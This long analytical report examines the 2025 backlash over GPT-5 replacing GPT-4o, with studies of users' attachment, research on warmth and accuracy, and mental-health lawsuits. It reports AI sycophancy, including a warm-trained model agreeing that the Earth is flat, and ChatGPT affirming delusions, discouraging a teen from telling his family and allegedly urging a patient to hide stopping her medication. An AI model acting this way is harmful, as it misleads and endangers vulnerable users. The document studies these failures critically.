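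Some users suspected that OpenAI had shortened GPT-5's answers to save money, as others had suspected of GPT-4 in 2023. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write less for this reason, though the company was short of computing power. Altman warned of a severe capacity shortage in the days after the launch, according to The Decoder (2025), and OpenAI later limited GPT-4.5 to its most expensive individual plan because of the hardware it needed.

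Paying customers also complained that the new system allowed them fewer messages. Within a day, OpenAI promised to double the GPT-5 limits for subscribers on Plus, the $20-a-month plan. On 12 August, it set the allowance for the reasoning model at 3,000 messages a week, with a smaller model available after that. The limits had nothing to do with personality, but they added to the feeling that the upgrade had taken something away.

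Losing the choice of model affected people with very different tastes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes users whose loss was mainly professional, such as a broken workflow, from those who felt bereft. Someone who had picked o3 for difficult analysis might never have cared about GPT-4o's warmth, but could be just as angry to find o3 gone. Some of the first group believed that the router was sending their questions to cheaper models. Platformer argues that the lack of warning made things worse for both groups.

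William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told Goldman he thought people were upset because each earlier generation of GPT had been a massive improvement and this one was "not noticeably better". That disappointment may have made users less tolerant of a new tone, but it can't explain why so many of them asked for an older model back.

### OpenAI brings GPT-4o back

During the Reddit session on 8 August, about a day after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, Altman wrote that the company would bring the model back for Plus users and watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. He also promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make it easier to request the reasoning model manually. The next day, The Decoder reported that OpenAI intended to make GPT-5 warmer after finishing the rollout and stabilising the service. Altman acknowledged that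 no single model suited everyone.

That weekend, Altman wrote a longer post about people's attachment to particular models. He described it as "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. He said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people "depended on in their workflows". Although the post was about attachment, this apology applies more to disrupted routines than to lost friendships.

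On 12 August, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu by default for all paying users and added a setting that showed other older models, including o3. Users could set GPT-5 to "Fast" or "Thinking", or choose "Auto" to let the router select between them. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew GPT-4o, which it did in February 2026.

The return of GPT-4o did not help people on the free plan. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* pointed out that they would have to pay $20 a month for a model that had been their default a week earlier, and that this left many vulnerable users without it.

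### The warmer GPT-5

OpenAI changed GPT-5's tone on 14 August, a week after the launch. The update came out about an hour before Altman and other executives had dinner with a group of reporters, according to a Verge account excerpted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. In its 15 August release note, OpenAI said users had found the first version "too reserved and professional" and that the new one would feel subtly more approachable. It would use small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and "Great start", or briefly recognise the user's circumstances.

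OpenAI said the update had not increased sycophancy, as measured by the same internal tests it had described in the system card. It gave no scores this time, so outsiders couldn't see whether the result had stayed at 0.052 or changed slightly within the margin of error. Tests built to catch serious flattery might also miss a habit of saying "Good question". If the model says this in response to every question, including bad ones, the compliment is sometimes untrue, though it would hardly mislead anyone about something important.

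The release note also defined sycophancy more narrowly than the launch announcement had. On 7 August, OpenAI described it as being excessively flattering or agreeable, but the 15 August note called it "excessive flattery that can feel insincere" and did not mention agreement. Under the second definition, a model could warmly endorse a bad decision and still pass if it sounded sincere. The difference may just be loose wording, since OpenAI says the tests were the same. The company admitted that making models warm but not sycophantic was still an open research problem.

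Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* presented the update as a surrender to the protesters. The headline goes beyond the evidence, because OpenAI had said the update would make GPT-5 warmer but denied that it would be more sycophantic, and the article includes no measurements that contradict this. But Tangermann was right that the company had acted under pressure.

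People who had liked the plainer GPT-5 objected at once. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* collected some of their replies to the announcement. Mark Valorian wanted ChatGPT to give him information sparingly and not "pretend to be human", and asked OpenAI not to make a silent majority suffer for a vocal minority. Another user, Gosucoder, thought the change favoured people who form attachments to AI over those who use it as a tool.

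Some developers were unhappy too. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one wrote that the "clinical aspect" of GPT-5 had been "really transformative" for their work. They were almost ready to release a product built on the model, and "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers where they had not seen it before. OpenAI had announced the change only for ChatGPT, but this developer was using the ordinary GPT-5 through the API. They acknowledged that what they saw might be a one-off, which is quite possible because a model's answers vary so much by chance.

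Nobody counted how many users wanted a warmer GPT-5 and how many wanted it left alone, so Valorian's claim of a silent majority is a guess, like any other estimate. According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), Altman wrote on 15 August that the real solution was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more. In the meantime, everyone who kept the default got the warmer version. OpenAI next updated the model on 3 October, to respond better to people in distress, and compared the update with that warmer version.

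### What OpenAI had misjudged

At the dinner on 14 August, Altman said that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout". Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that the company had assumed nearly everyone would welcome a better model. It had not considered that some users had formed a parasocial relationship with GPT-4o, a one-sided bond like those people form with celebrities. Altman had felt "not an ounce" of grief over the old model. He told the reporters that OpenAI had learned what it means to change a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day.

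According to Roytburg, Altman said that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, but he did not explain how OpenAI had arrived at this figure. With 700 million weekly users, even a tenth of 1% would be 700,000 people.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Alex Heath of The Verge four days after the launch that OpenAI had removed the old models to make ChatGPT simpler, not to save money. In the interview, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, he said users had consistently told the company that they did not want to work out which model to use for which question. Altman had called the old menu a "very confusing mess". Turley still thought the simpler approach was right for most people, but said that failing to keep GPT-4o available for a while "was a miss".

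He identified two errors behind it. OpenAI had expected its most demanding users to be on the $200-a-month Pro plan, where he said it had kept the old models, and had not realised how many were on cheaper plans. He was also surprised that people felt so strongly about one model rather than ChatGPT as a whole, especially since he believed GPT-5 had dealt with much of the criticism of GPT-4o, including criticism of its manner.

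That second surprise is understandable after the events of April. The loudest complaints about GPT-4o had come from people who thought it flattered them too much, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to address those complaints. Users who were content with GPT-4o had little reason to say so until OpenAI removed it.

The dissatisfaction wasn't visible in the usage figures either, since someone who hated GPT-5 but kept using it would still have counted as an active user. Turley told Heath that growth was strong and in line with expectations, and Altman said at the dinner that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. Turley concluded that OpenAI also had to spend time where its heaviest users talked, because the data "might not actually show their sentiment adequately".

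## What had users lost when GPT-4o was removed?

After GPT-5 launched, a Reddit user accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" in a post that received 10,000 upvotes. "4o wasn't just a tool for me," the user wrote, according to Platformer. They said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression and had felt human. The user was complaining about losing something useful and something like a friend, and about how OpenAI treated its customers.

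Researchers who studied the protest have generally said that users lost a companion, a working tool, or the right to choose which model they talked to. Each loss calls for a different remedy. Someone who relied on GPT-4o for work needs notice and a version that stays the same, while someone who objects to losing the choice might be content with a menu of models. A grieving user may not accept any new model, however warm. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o for paying users can't show which loss they were protesting, because it restored the companion, the tool and the choice all at once.

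Most of the evidence comes from two collections of posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, published between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, published up to the end of March 2026. GPT-4o mini classified these posts using Wu's written rules. Posting peaked in February 2026, when OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so Wu's figures describe the whole campaign more than the first reaction.

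### A companion

About 27% of the posts Lai studied expressed attachment to GPT-4o. Some users had given it a name. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote, and another had lost "Solace" because their type of account no longer offered the model. A third wished they had been able to say goodbye. These users saw GPT-4o itself as their companion and did not accept a different model in ChatGPT as a substitute.

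The share of posts showing attachment would be higher under a broader definition. Lai's coders marked 33% of the posts as treating GPT-4o as more than a tool. The 27% total for attachment must exclude this theme, since the theme alone covers more posts. Nearly 59% of the posts matched none of the ten themes, so most posts under the hashtag give little indication of why people wanted the model back.

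Attachment was also the most common reason in Wu's results, but by a small margin. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and each of these posts could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
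| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public interest and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |
| Other reasons | 1.6% |

Differences of a few points in this table mean little, because Wu has barely begun to check the coding. So far, one person has recoded the reasons given in 200 posts and compared the results with those of five language models. Agreement ranged from moderate to good, depending on the reason.

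Users seem to have expressed attachment to GPT-4o more often in Japanese than in English. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, over 90% of them from X. Naito classed 78% of the Japanese posts as expressing attachment, compared with 38% of the English posts, which contained more insults, jokes and criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes the difference to culture, saying that Japanese users are more likely to define themselves through their relationships, and so to experience the change as the loss of a relationship.

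However, Naito did not measure how people defined themselves or explain how the 150 posts were chosen from the search results. Japanese and English speakers on X may also differ in age or in what they use ChatGPT for. Naito and GPT-5 each sorted the posts, and Naito alone settled the 27 on which they disagreed. Unclear posts went to whichever category had the stronger emotional tone, and posts with an ambiguous tone were more common in Japanese. This probably widened the 40-point gap, though it probably doesn't explain all of it.

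Companion apps are a useful comparison because people join them for a relationship. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning users. Companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. It found no such shift at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023.

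Grief was only part of the reaction. Two researchers read 100 posts that a program had labelled sad, and found that 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, while posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63.

In a survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing several things for ever. On a scale of 0 to 100, the users rated their expected mourning at 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. They expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, but to be about as disappointed by losing either. The researchers recruited these users through Replika's official channels, which probably attract its keenest customers, and people may predict their own grief badly.

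People can also mourn a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, some users held digital funerals, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026). Jaime Banks, a researcher who heard from dozens of users, told Scientific American that they understood what the chatbot was, and summed up their view as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

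De Freitas and other researchers have since compared Replika with ChatGPT in a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They collected 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's change and the launch of GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts about losing a chatbot the user was attached to, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

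Sadness increased by 2.67 standard deviations among Replika users and 1.41 among ChatGPT users, according to El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?*. Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak* reports that anger, irritation and surprise dominated among ChatGPT users. This is consistent with some people treating ChatGPT as a companion while many others did not.

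The ChatGPT figures are harder to interpret than the Replika ones. They show that expressions of loss increased, but they don't separate the effect of losing GPT-4o from that of OpenAI's other changes. The router failure and the new message limits also gave people reasons to complain, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users during the 30 days. According to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026), a language model classified the posts, although two of the researchers checked 350 by hand.

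### Had the empathy gone?

Many protesters said that newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They used 14 scripted conversations of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini (a small reasoning model) and GPT-5-mini (the small version of GPT-5). A language model then scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six scales, three of which appear below.

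| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini hardly differed in empathy, but GPT-5-mini was better at detecting when a user was in danger. In a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini was also more likely to give advice that, under the scoring rules, should come from a professional. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in how the models handle risk for a loss of empathy.

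Their test can't support that conclusion, mainly because it did not reproduce what the protesters had experienced. Most friendly conversations in ChatGPT went to GPT-5's fast model, not to a mini version. Keeman and Keeman also used the API, with a system prompt that told every model to provide emotional support and "be warm". If GPT-5's default manner was the problem, this prompt could have removed the difference they were looking for.

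The scoring is another weakness, because the median empathy score was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which left little room for a better one to stand out. The scores came from a language model on EmpathyC, a platform owned by the first author's company, and the researchers had not yet compared them with human experts' scores. By contrast, Surge AI's human evaluators had often found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent than GPT-5.

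Even a flawless version of this test would miss part of the loss people described. The scripted user's messages don't depend on the model's replies, so shared jokes or habits can't develop. A new model might be just as kind as GPT-4o and still not be the one a person had talked with for a year.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments, because its answers varied more than GPT-5-mini's. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it inspired no comparable devotion. They explain that few ordinary users talked with o4-mini, which is plausible, but nobody has asked GPT-4o's admirers whether they were thinking of a few outstanding replies. The scores are also averaged across 14 very different scripts, so some of the variation reflects the subjects of the conversations rather than the model's unpredictability.

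The study gives reason to doubt that every GPT-5 model had become less empathetic under all conditions. It doesn't establish whether GPT-5 in ChatGPT felt colder in August 2025. Its comparison of crisis detection is probably more useful than its comparison of empathy.

### A working tool

Lai reports that about 13% of the posts showed "instrumental dependency", meaning that people relied on GPT-4o to get things done. One user who ran a creative business called the model's removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Another complained that GPT-5 was less creative and asked why OpenAI would give up its strength.

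However, most of the 13% (192 posts) isn't about work. The coders marked only 55 posts, or 3.7% of the whole collection, for productivity, and 143 for "personal relevance", which Lai's rules define as feeling confident, validated and understood. Those feelings sound more like what people said about a companion.

Work was a minor subject in the other collections too. In Wu's, personalised support and a history of working together appear in 4.5% of the posts clear enough to classify, and this category includes study and everyday decisions as well as work. Naito assigned only 14 of the 150 posts to changes in habits or comparisons of performance.

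The small share of posts about work shows that work was not what united this campaign, but it is weak evidence of how much work the change disrupted. The hashtag names GPT-4o, so people who missed o3 had no reason to use it. A company whose prompts had stopped working might have contacted OpenAI or switched to another model without posting anything.

For many users, GPT-4o was both a tool and a companion. Of the posts Wu studied about personalised support and working together, nearly 63% also gave trust or the relationship as a reason. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that companionship had usually developed unintentionally from practical use. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which compares heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, places assistant and companion on a continuum.

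### The right to choose

One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called it "a basic right". Lai argues that the loss of choice turned many private disappointments into a collective protest. To test this, Lai used a program to search the posts for phrases about lost choice, such as "no option" or "forced", and words about rights, such as "democracy" or "consent".

Among posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. They were not clearly more likely to use the language of grief and betrayal. Lai takes this as a sign that losing the choice led people to make demands about rights, rather than simply intensifying every kind of complaint.

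Of the 31 posts with words of compulsion, such as "forced", 16 (51.6%) also used the language of rights. Among the 41 posts that described losing the choice more neutrally, the rate was 14.6%, no higher than usual. The 51.6% figure is the most striking but also the least secure, because it comes from so few posts. Ten accounts wrote 28% of Lai's whole collection, so a few persistent people could account for much of a group this small.

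The method may also account for part of the association. People who complain that they can't choose will naturally mention a right to choose. Some of the phrases seem to overlap, since Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of compulsion and "consent" alone as an example of the language of rights.

The program also missed most of the posts that mentioned lost choice. It found 83, only about a tenth of those the human coders had identified. Judging by Lai's accuracy figures, the coders had found about 660, or roughly 45% of the collection. The comparison of 27.7% with 14.9% therefore puts hundreds of posts about lost choice in the wrong group. Random errors of this kind usually hide a difference rather than create one, but the 83 posts the program found had the bluntest wording and may not be typical.

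The human coding is better evidence for the importance of choice than the comparison Lai emphasises. It gives 45% for choice and 27% for attachment, though the 45% includes posts that only objected to the change coming without warning. By the same calculation, about 23% of posts said outright that OpenAI had removed the choice or forced the change on users.

In Wu's collection, 34% of the posts that cited users' rights gave no other reason, the highest proportion for any main reason. Among the posts in which users made demands, 46% included a demand for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% for access to GPT-4o, and 20% for more control over which model they used.

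Choice and companionship are hard to separate, because a company that controls the model can end the relationship. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. When the update made their companion cold, users rated their expected mourning at an average of 51 out of 100 if they could not go back to the old version and 39 if they could. When the update changed nothing, and the researchers did not mention going back, the average was 8. The option to go back reduced expected mourning by about a quarter, but much of it remained. Because the update was imaginary, the size of the effect in real life is uncertain.

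The universities of Surrey and Cardiff surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps. Those who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*. The survey can't show whether the belief or the feeling came first, since people who already felt insecure may have paid more attention to the company's power.

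*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who wrote instructions to preserve their companion's character or moved it to another company's chatbot. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that others were using the API to build their own version of GPT-4o. Lai thinks users turned to protest because they couldn't move a companion that existed only in GPT-4o to another service. But people who managed to keep their companion had less reason to continue posting under #keep4o, so Lai could easily have missed them.

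### What a hashtag cannot count

Lai's 27% is a share of posts in a campaign to keep GPT-4o, written by people who already wanted it back. People who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change would not have used the hashtag. The posts came from 381 accounts, about one for every 1.8 million people who used ChatGPT each week. As long as the same few hundred people posted, the collection could look much the same whether ten thousand or ten million people were mourning GPT-4o.

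The share of posts is also not the same as the share of people, because some accounts posted far more than others. More than half of the accounts in Lai's collection posted once, while one posted 79 times. The accounts in Wu's collection averaged nearly ten posts each. Many of the writers were also trying to change a decision, and 231 of the 598 replies in Lai's collection were addressed to Altman. These writers may have chosen the argument they thought most likely to persuade him, whether or not it was what troubled them most.

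These biases may not all exaggerate the loss. Someone embarrassed about having an AI companion might grieve without telling anyone. However, Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small study of online discussions, notes that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. The Reddit study in *Nature Human Behaviour* included satisfied users and posts from before the update, but people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably among its heaviest users, as De Freitas acknowledges.

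The posts are still good evidence that people experienced all three kinds of loss. Users describe each in their own words, often in the same post, and Replika's users had reacted similarly to a different company's update. The evidence for ranking the losses is much weaker. Attachment comes first in Wu's table, while lost choice comes first in Lai's human coding, and either result could change if the researchers drew their categories differently.

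Surveys of the general public give a better idea of how many people might be affected. Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40% of those under 50, use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. These figures include anyone who has asked any chatbot for relationship advice, so the share who felt attached to GPT-4o could be far smaller. To estimate how many did, researchers would have had to survey a random sample of GPT-4o users, ideally before OpenAI removed the model. OpenAI could at least count how many people kept choosing GPT-4o after it returned, but that would not show whether they wanted a friend, a familiar tool or simply the option.

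## Can a chatbot be warm without flattering or endangering people?

Many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back said they missed its warmth, but OpenAI was more worried about the model. Days before launching GPT-5, it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

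OpenAI could give users the warmth they asked for without misleading any of them only if a chatbot can be warm without flattering them. If it can, GPT-5 did not have to be cold to be honest.

### Training models to be warmer

The most direct test is an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They define warmth as how much a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions, such as friendliness and trustworthiness. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 answers from 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama on the rewritten answers.

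The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate in medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

They also added personal remarks to the questions. In one example, a user writes that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm one says it is sorry to hear how they feel and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

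| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is higher than most of these averages, so it probably describes particular models and conditions.

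Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had simply damaged the models. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these tests would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

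In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models, including GPT-4o, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 below. When the researchers instructed models to be warm instead of training them to be, accuracy also tended to fall, but by less and not as consistently.

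The experiment tested one rather extreme kind of warmth. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o. These called for "extremely warm" messages, as if from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", that reassured users and validated their feelings. The models may have learned these habits along with the tone. One warm model's answer to a question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000 included an apology for "the mix-up earlier", an assurance that the user was "absolutely right" and the wrong name.

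The preprint's title says warmth "makes" models less reliable, but the published version says only that it "can" reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of making a model warm may not have the same effect, and that companies may balance warmth and accuracy better than they did. The version of GPT-4o they trained, from August 2024, is older than the ones users found flattering.

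### Was warmth the cause?

A cold rewrite also changes the answers, so it can't show how the conversations alone affect a model. To measure that effect, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, gathered 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained three small models on the original answers, and again on warm rewrites.

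The models trained on the original answers also got worse, often by at least as much as the warm ones. Both studies used the same three sets of questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the warm versions scored less than half a point higher than the versions with no change of tone, averaged over these sets and all three models. Shi and colleagues conclude that warmth is not the root cause of the errors. They blame a mismatch between the long, chatty conversations used for training and the short factual questions in the tests.

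This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in the first study stayed accurate after training on the same conversations. The studies may disagree because Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily. In the first study, too, only the smallest model lost general knowledge.

Shi and colleagues' own results also include evidence that a warm style can do harm without any training. When they instructed GPT-4o mini to be warm in every situation, its general knowledge score fell from 73.2% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts produced the best score of the eight prompts they tried. The effect of constant warmth varied widely, though. It raised a small Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 64.6% and halved its medical reasoning score.

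The reply provides weaker evidence about flattery than about accuracy. On its sycophancy test, the three models resisted the user's view only 4 to 6% of the time even before the researchers trained them, so training them to be warmer could hardly have lowered their scores.

In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set that resembled the test questions. They compared answers that were always warm with answers whose tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user pressed for agreement, and warm for emotional support. Constant warmth lowered the three models' honesty scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. With the varied tone, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. The firm answers probably differed in content as well as tone, so warmth probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, both studies are compatible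 with the view that warmth does the most damage when a model applies it to everything.

### Crises and lawsuits

None of these experiments involved a person in trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension. The basic fault was that ChatGPT presented these claims as true, though its friendly language may have made them more persuasive.

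Adam Raine began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died on 11 April, about two weeks before OpenAI released the update it soon withdrew for flattering users. That update almost certainly played no part in his death, unless he was among the few users who tested it early. If he was using the default model, his last conversations were with the late March version, which OpenAI later restored to fix the flattery.

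Adam's father, Matthew Raine, objects to the chatbot's warmth as well as its tendency to agree. In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, he describes "fake human empathy" that his son seemed to believe, and says the chatbot sycophantically justified unhealthy ideas when it should have checked them. OpenAI denies responsibility and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, argued in court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

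The Raine case was still in litigation in August 2026, and many others have followed it. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that a court had combined a number of the cases into one California proceeding. It asked people to reserve judgement, since first filings often leave out much of what happened. By 1 December the proceeding covered 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

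State governments have sued OpenAI too. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent.

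One of the private suits concerns a woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Her parents allege that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication and urged her to hide this from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI has said publicly that she used a model it has since discontinued. OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available to paying users for the six months before her death because so many people had asked for it.

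The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how dangerous warmth is. Some plaintiffs accuse ChatGPT of helping people plan violence against others, which a cold model could also do. Reporters and lawyers look for the worst cases, so the cases they collect can't show how often such crises happen, or whether they are more common among ChatGPT users than among similar people who don't use it. Someone already becoming ill may also turn to a chatbot because of the illness.

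Where the records are genuine, the conversations show that ChatGPT gave some very vulnerable people answers that no responsible adviser would have given. Those answers are a fault in the product even when nobody can establish that they caused a death.

To establish cause, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to different versions of a chatbot and follow them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did something close to this in late 2024, studying 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a more human-like voice made no difference to participants' wellbeing. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most fared worst. But people who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more, and a study this small and short would be unlikely to detect a rare crisis.

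### What OpenAI's estimates measure

OpenAI has far more data on this than any reporter. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two, though some users belong to more than one group.

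The true numbers could be much higher or lower. OpenAI warns that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 (0.05%), those mistakes would make up about five in every seven people counted as showing signs of psychosis or mania. The system must also miss some people, including anyone who never mentions their symptoms to ChatGPT.

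Even if the estimates were accurate, they would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. Among hundreds of millions of people, many will have a mental health crisis in any week, whatever software they use. To show an effect, OpenAI would need to compare users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or compare the same users before and after a change of model, and it published neither comparison.

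According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company analysed this sample after releasing GPT-5. The estimates therefore don't cover the period when GPT-4o was the default model, and they can't show whether its warmth made attachment more common.

Altman had written that serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. But that range includes everyone who might be susceptible, most of whom will never have a crisis with a chatbot.

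### Was GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o?

Outside researchers who compared the two models generally favoured GPT-5. In October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it also gave advice tailored to conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, instead of simply recommending a crisis hotline. But GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation.

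The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 performed significantly better in simulated mental health crises. The model still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

Long conversations matter because many of the reported crises developed over weeks or months. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In October it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In a later post on sensitive conversations, it still described recognizing risks that only become clear over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

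OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 answers. They found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about severe symptoms such as psychosis, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

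These reviews don't show that a colder manner made GPT-5 safer. OpenAI scored the October version against the GPT-5 of 15 August with an automated test, and its results suggest otherwise:

| Type of difficult conversation | August version: acceptable answers | October version: acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% |

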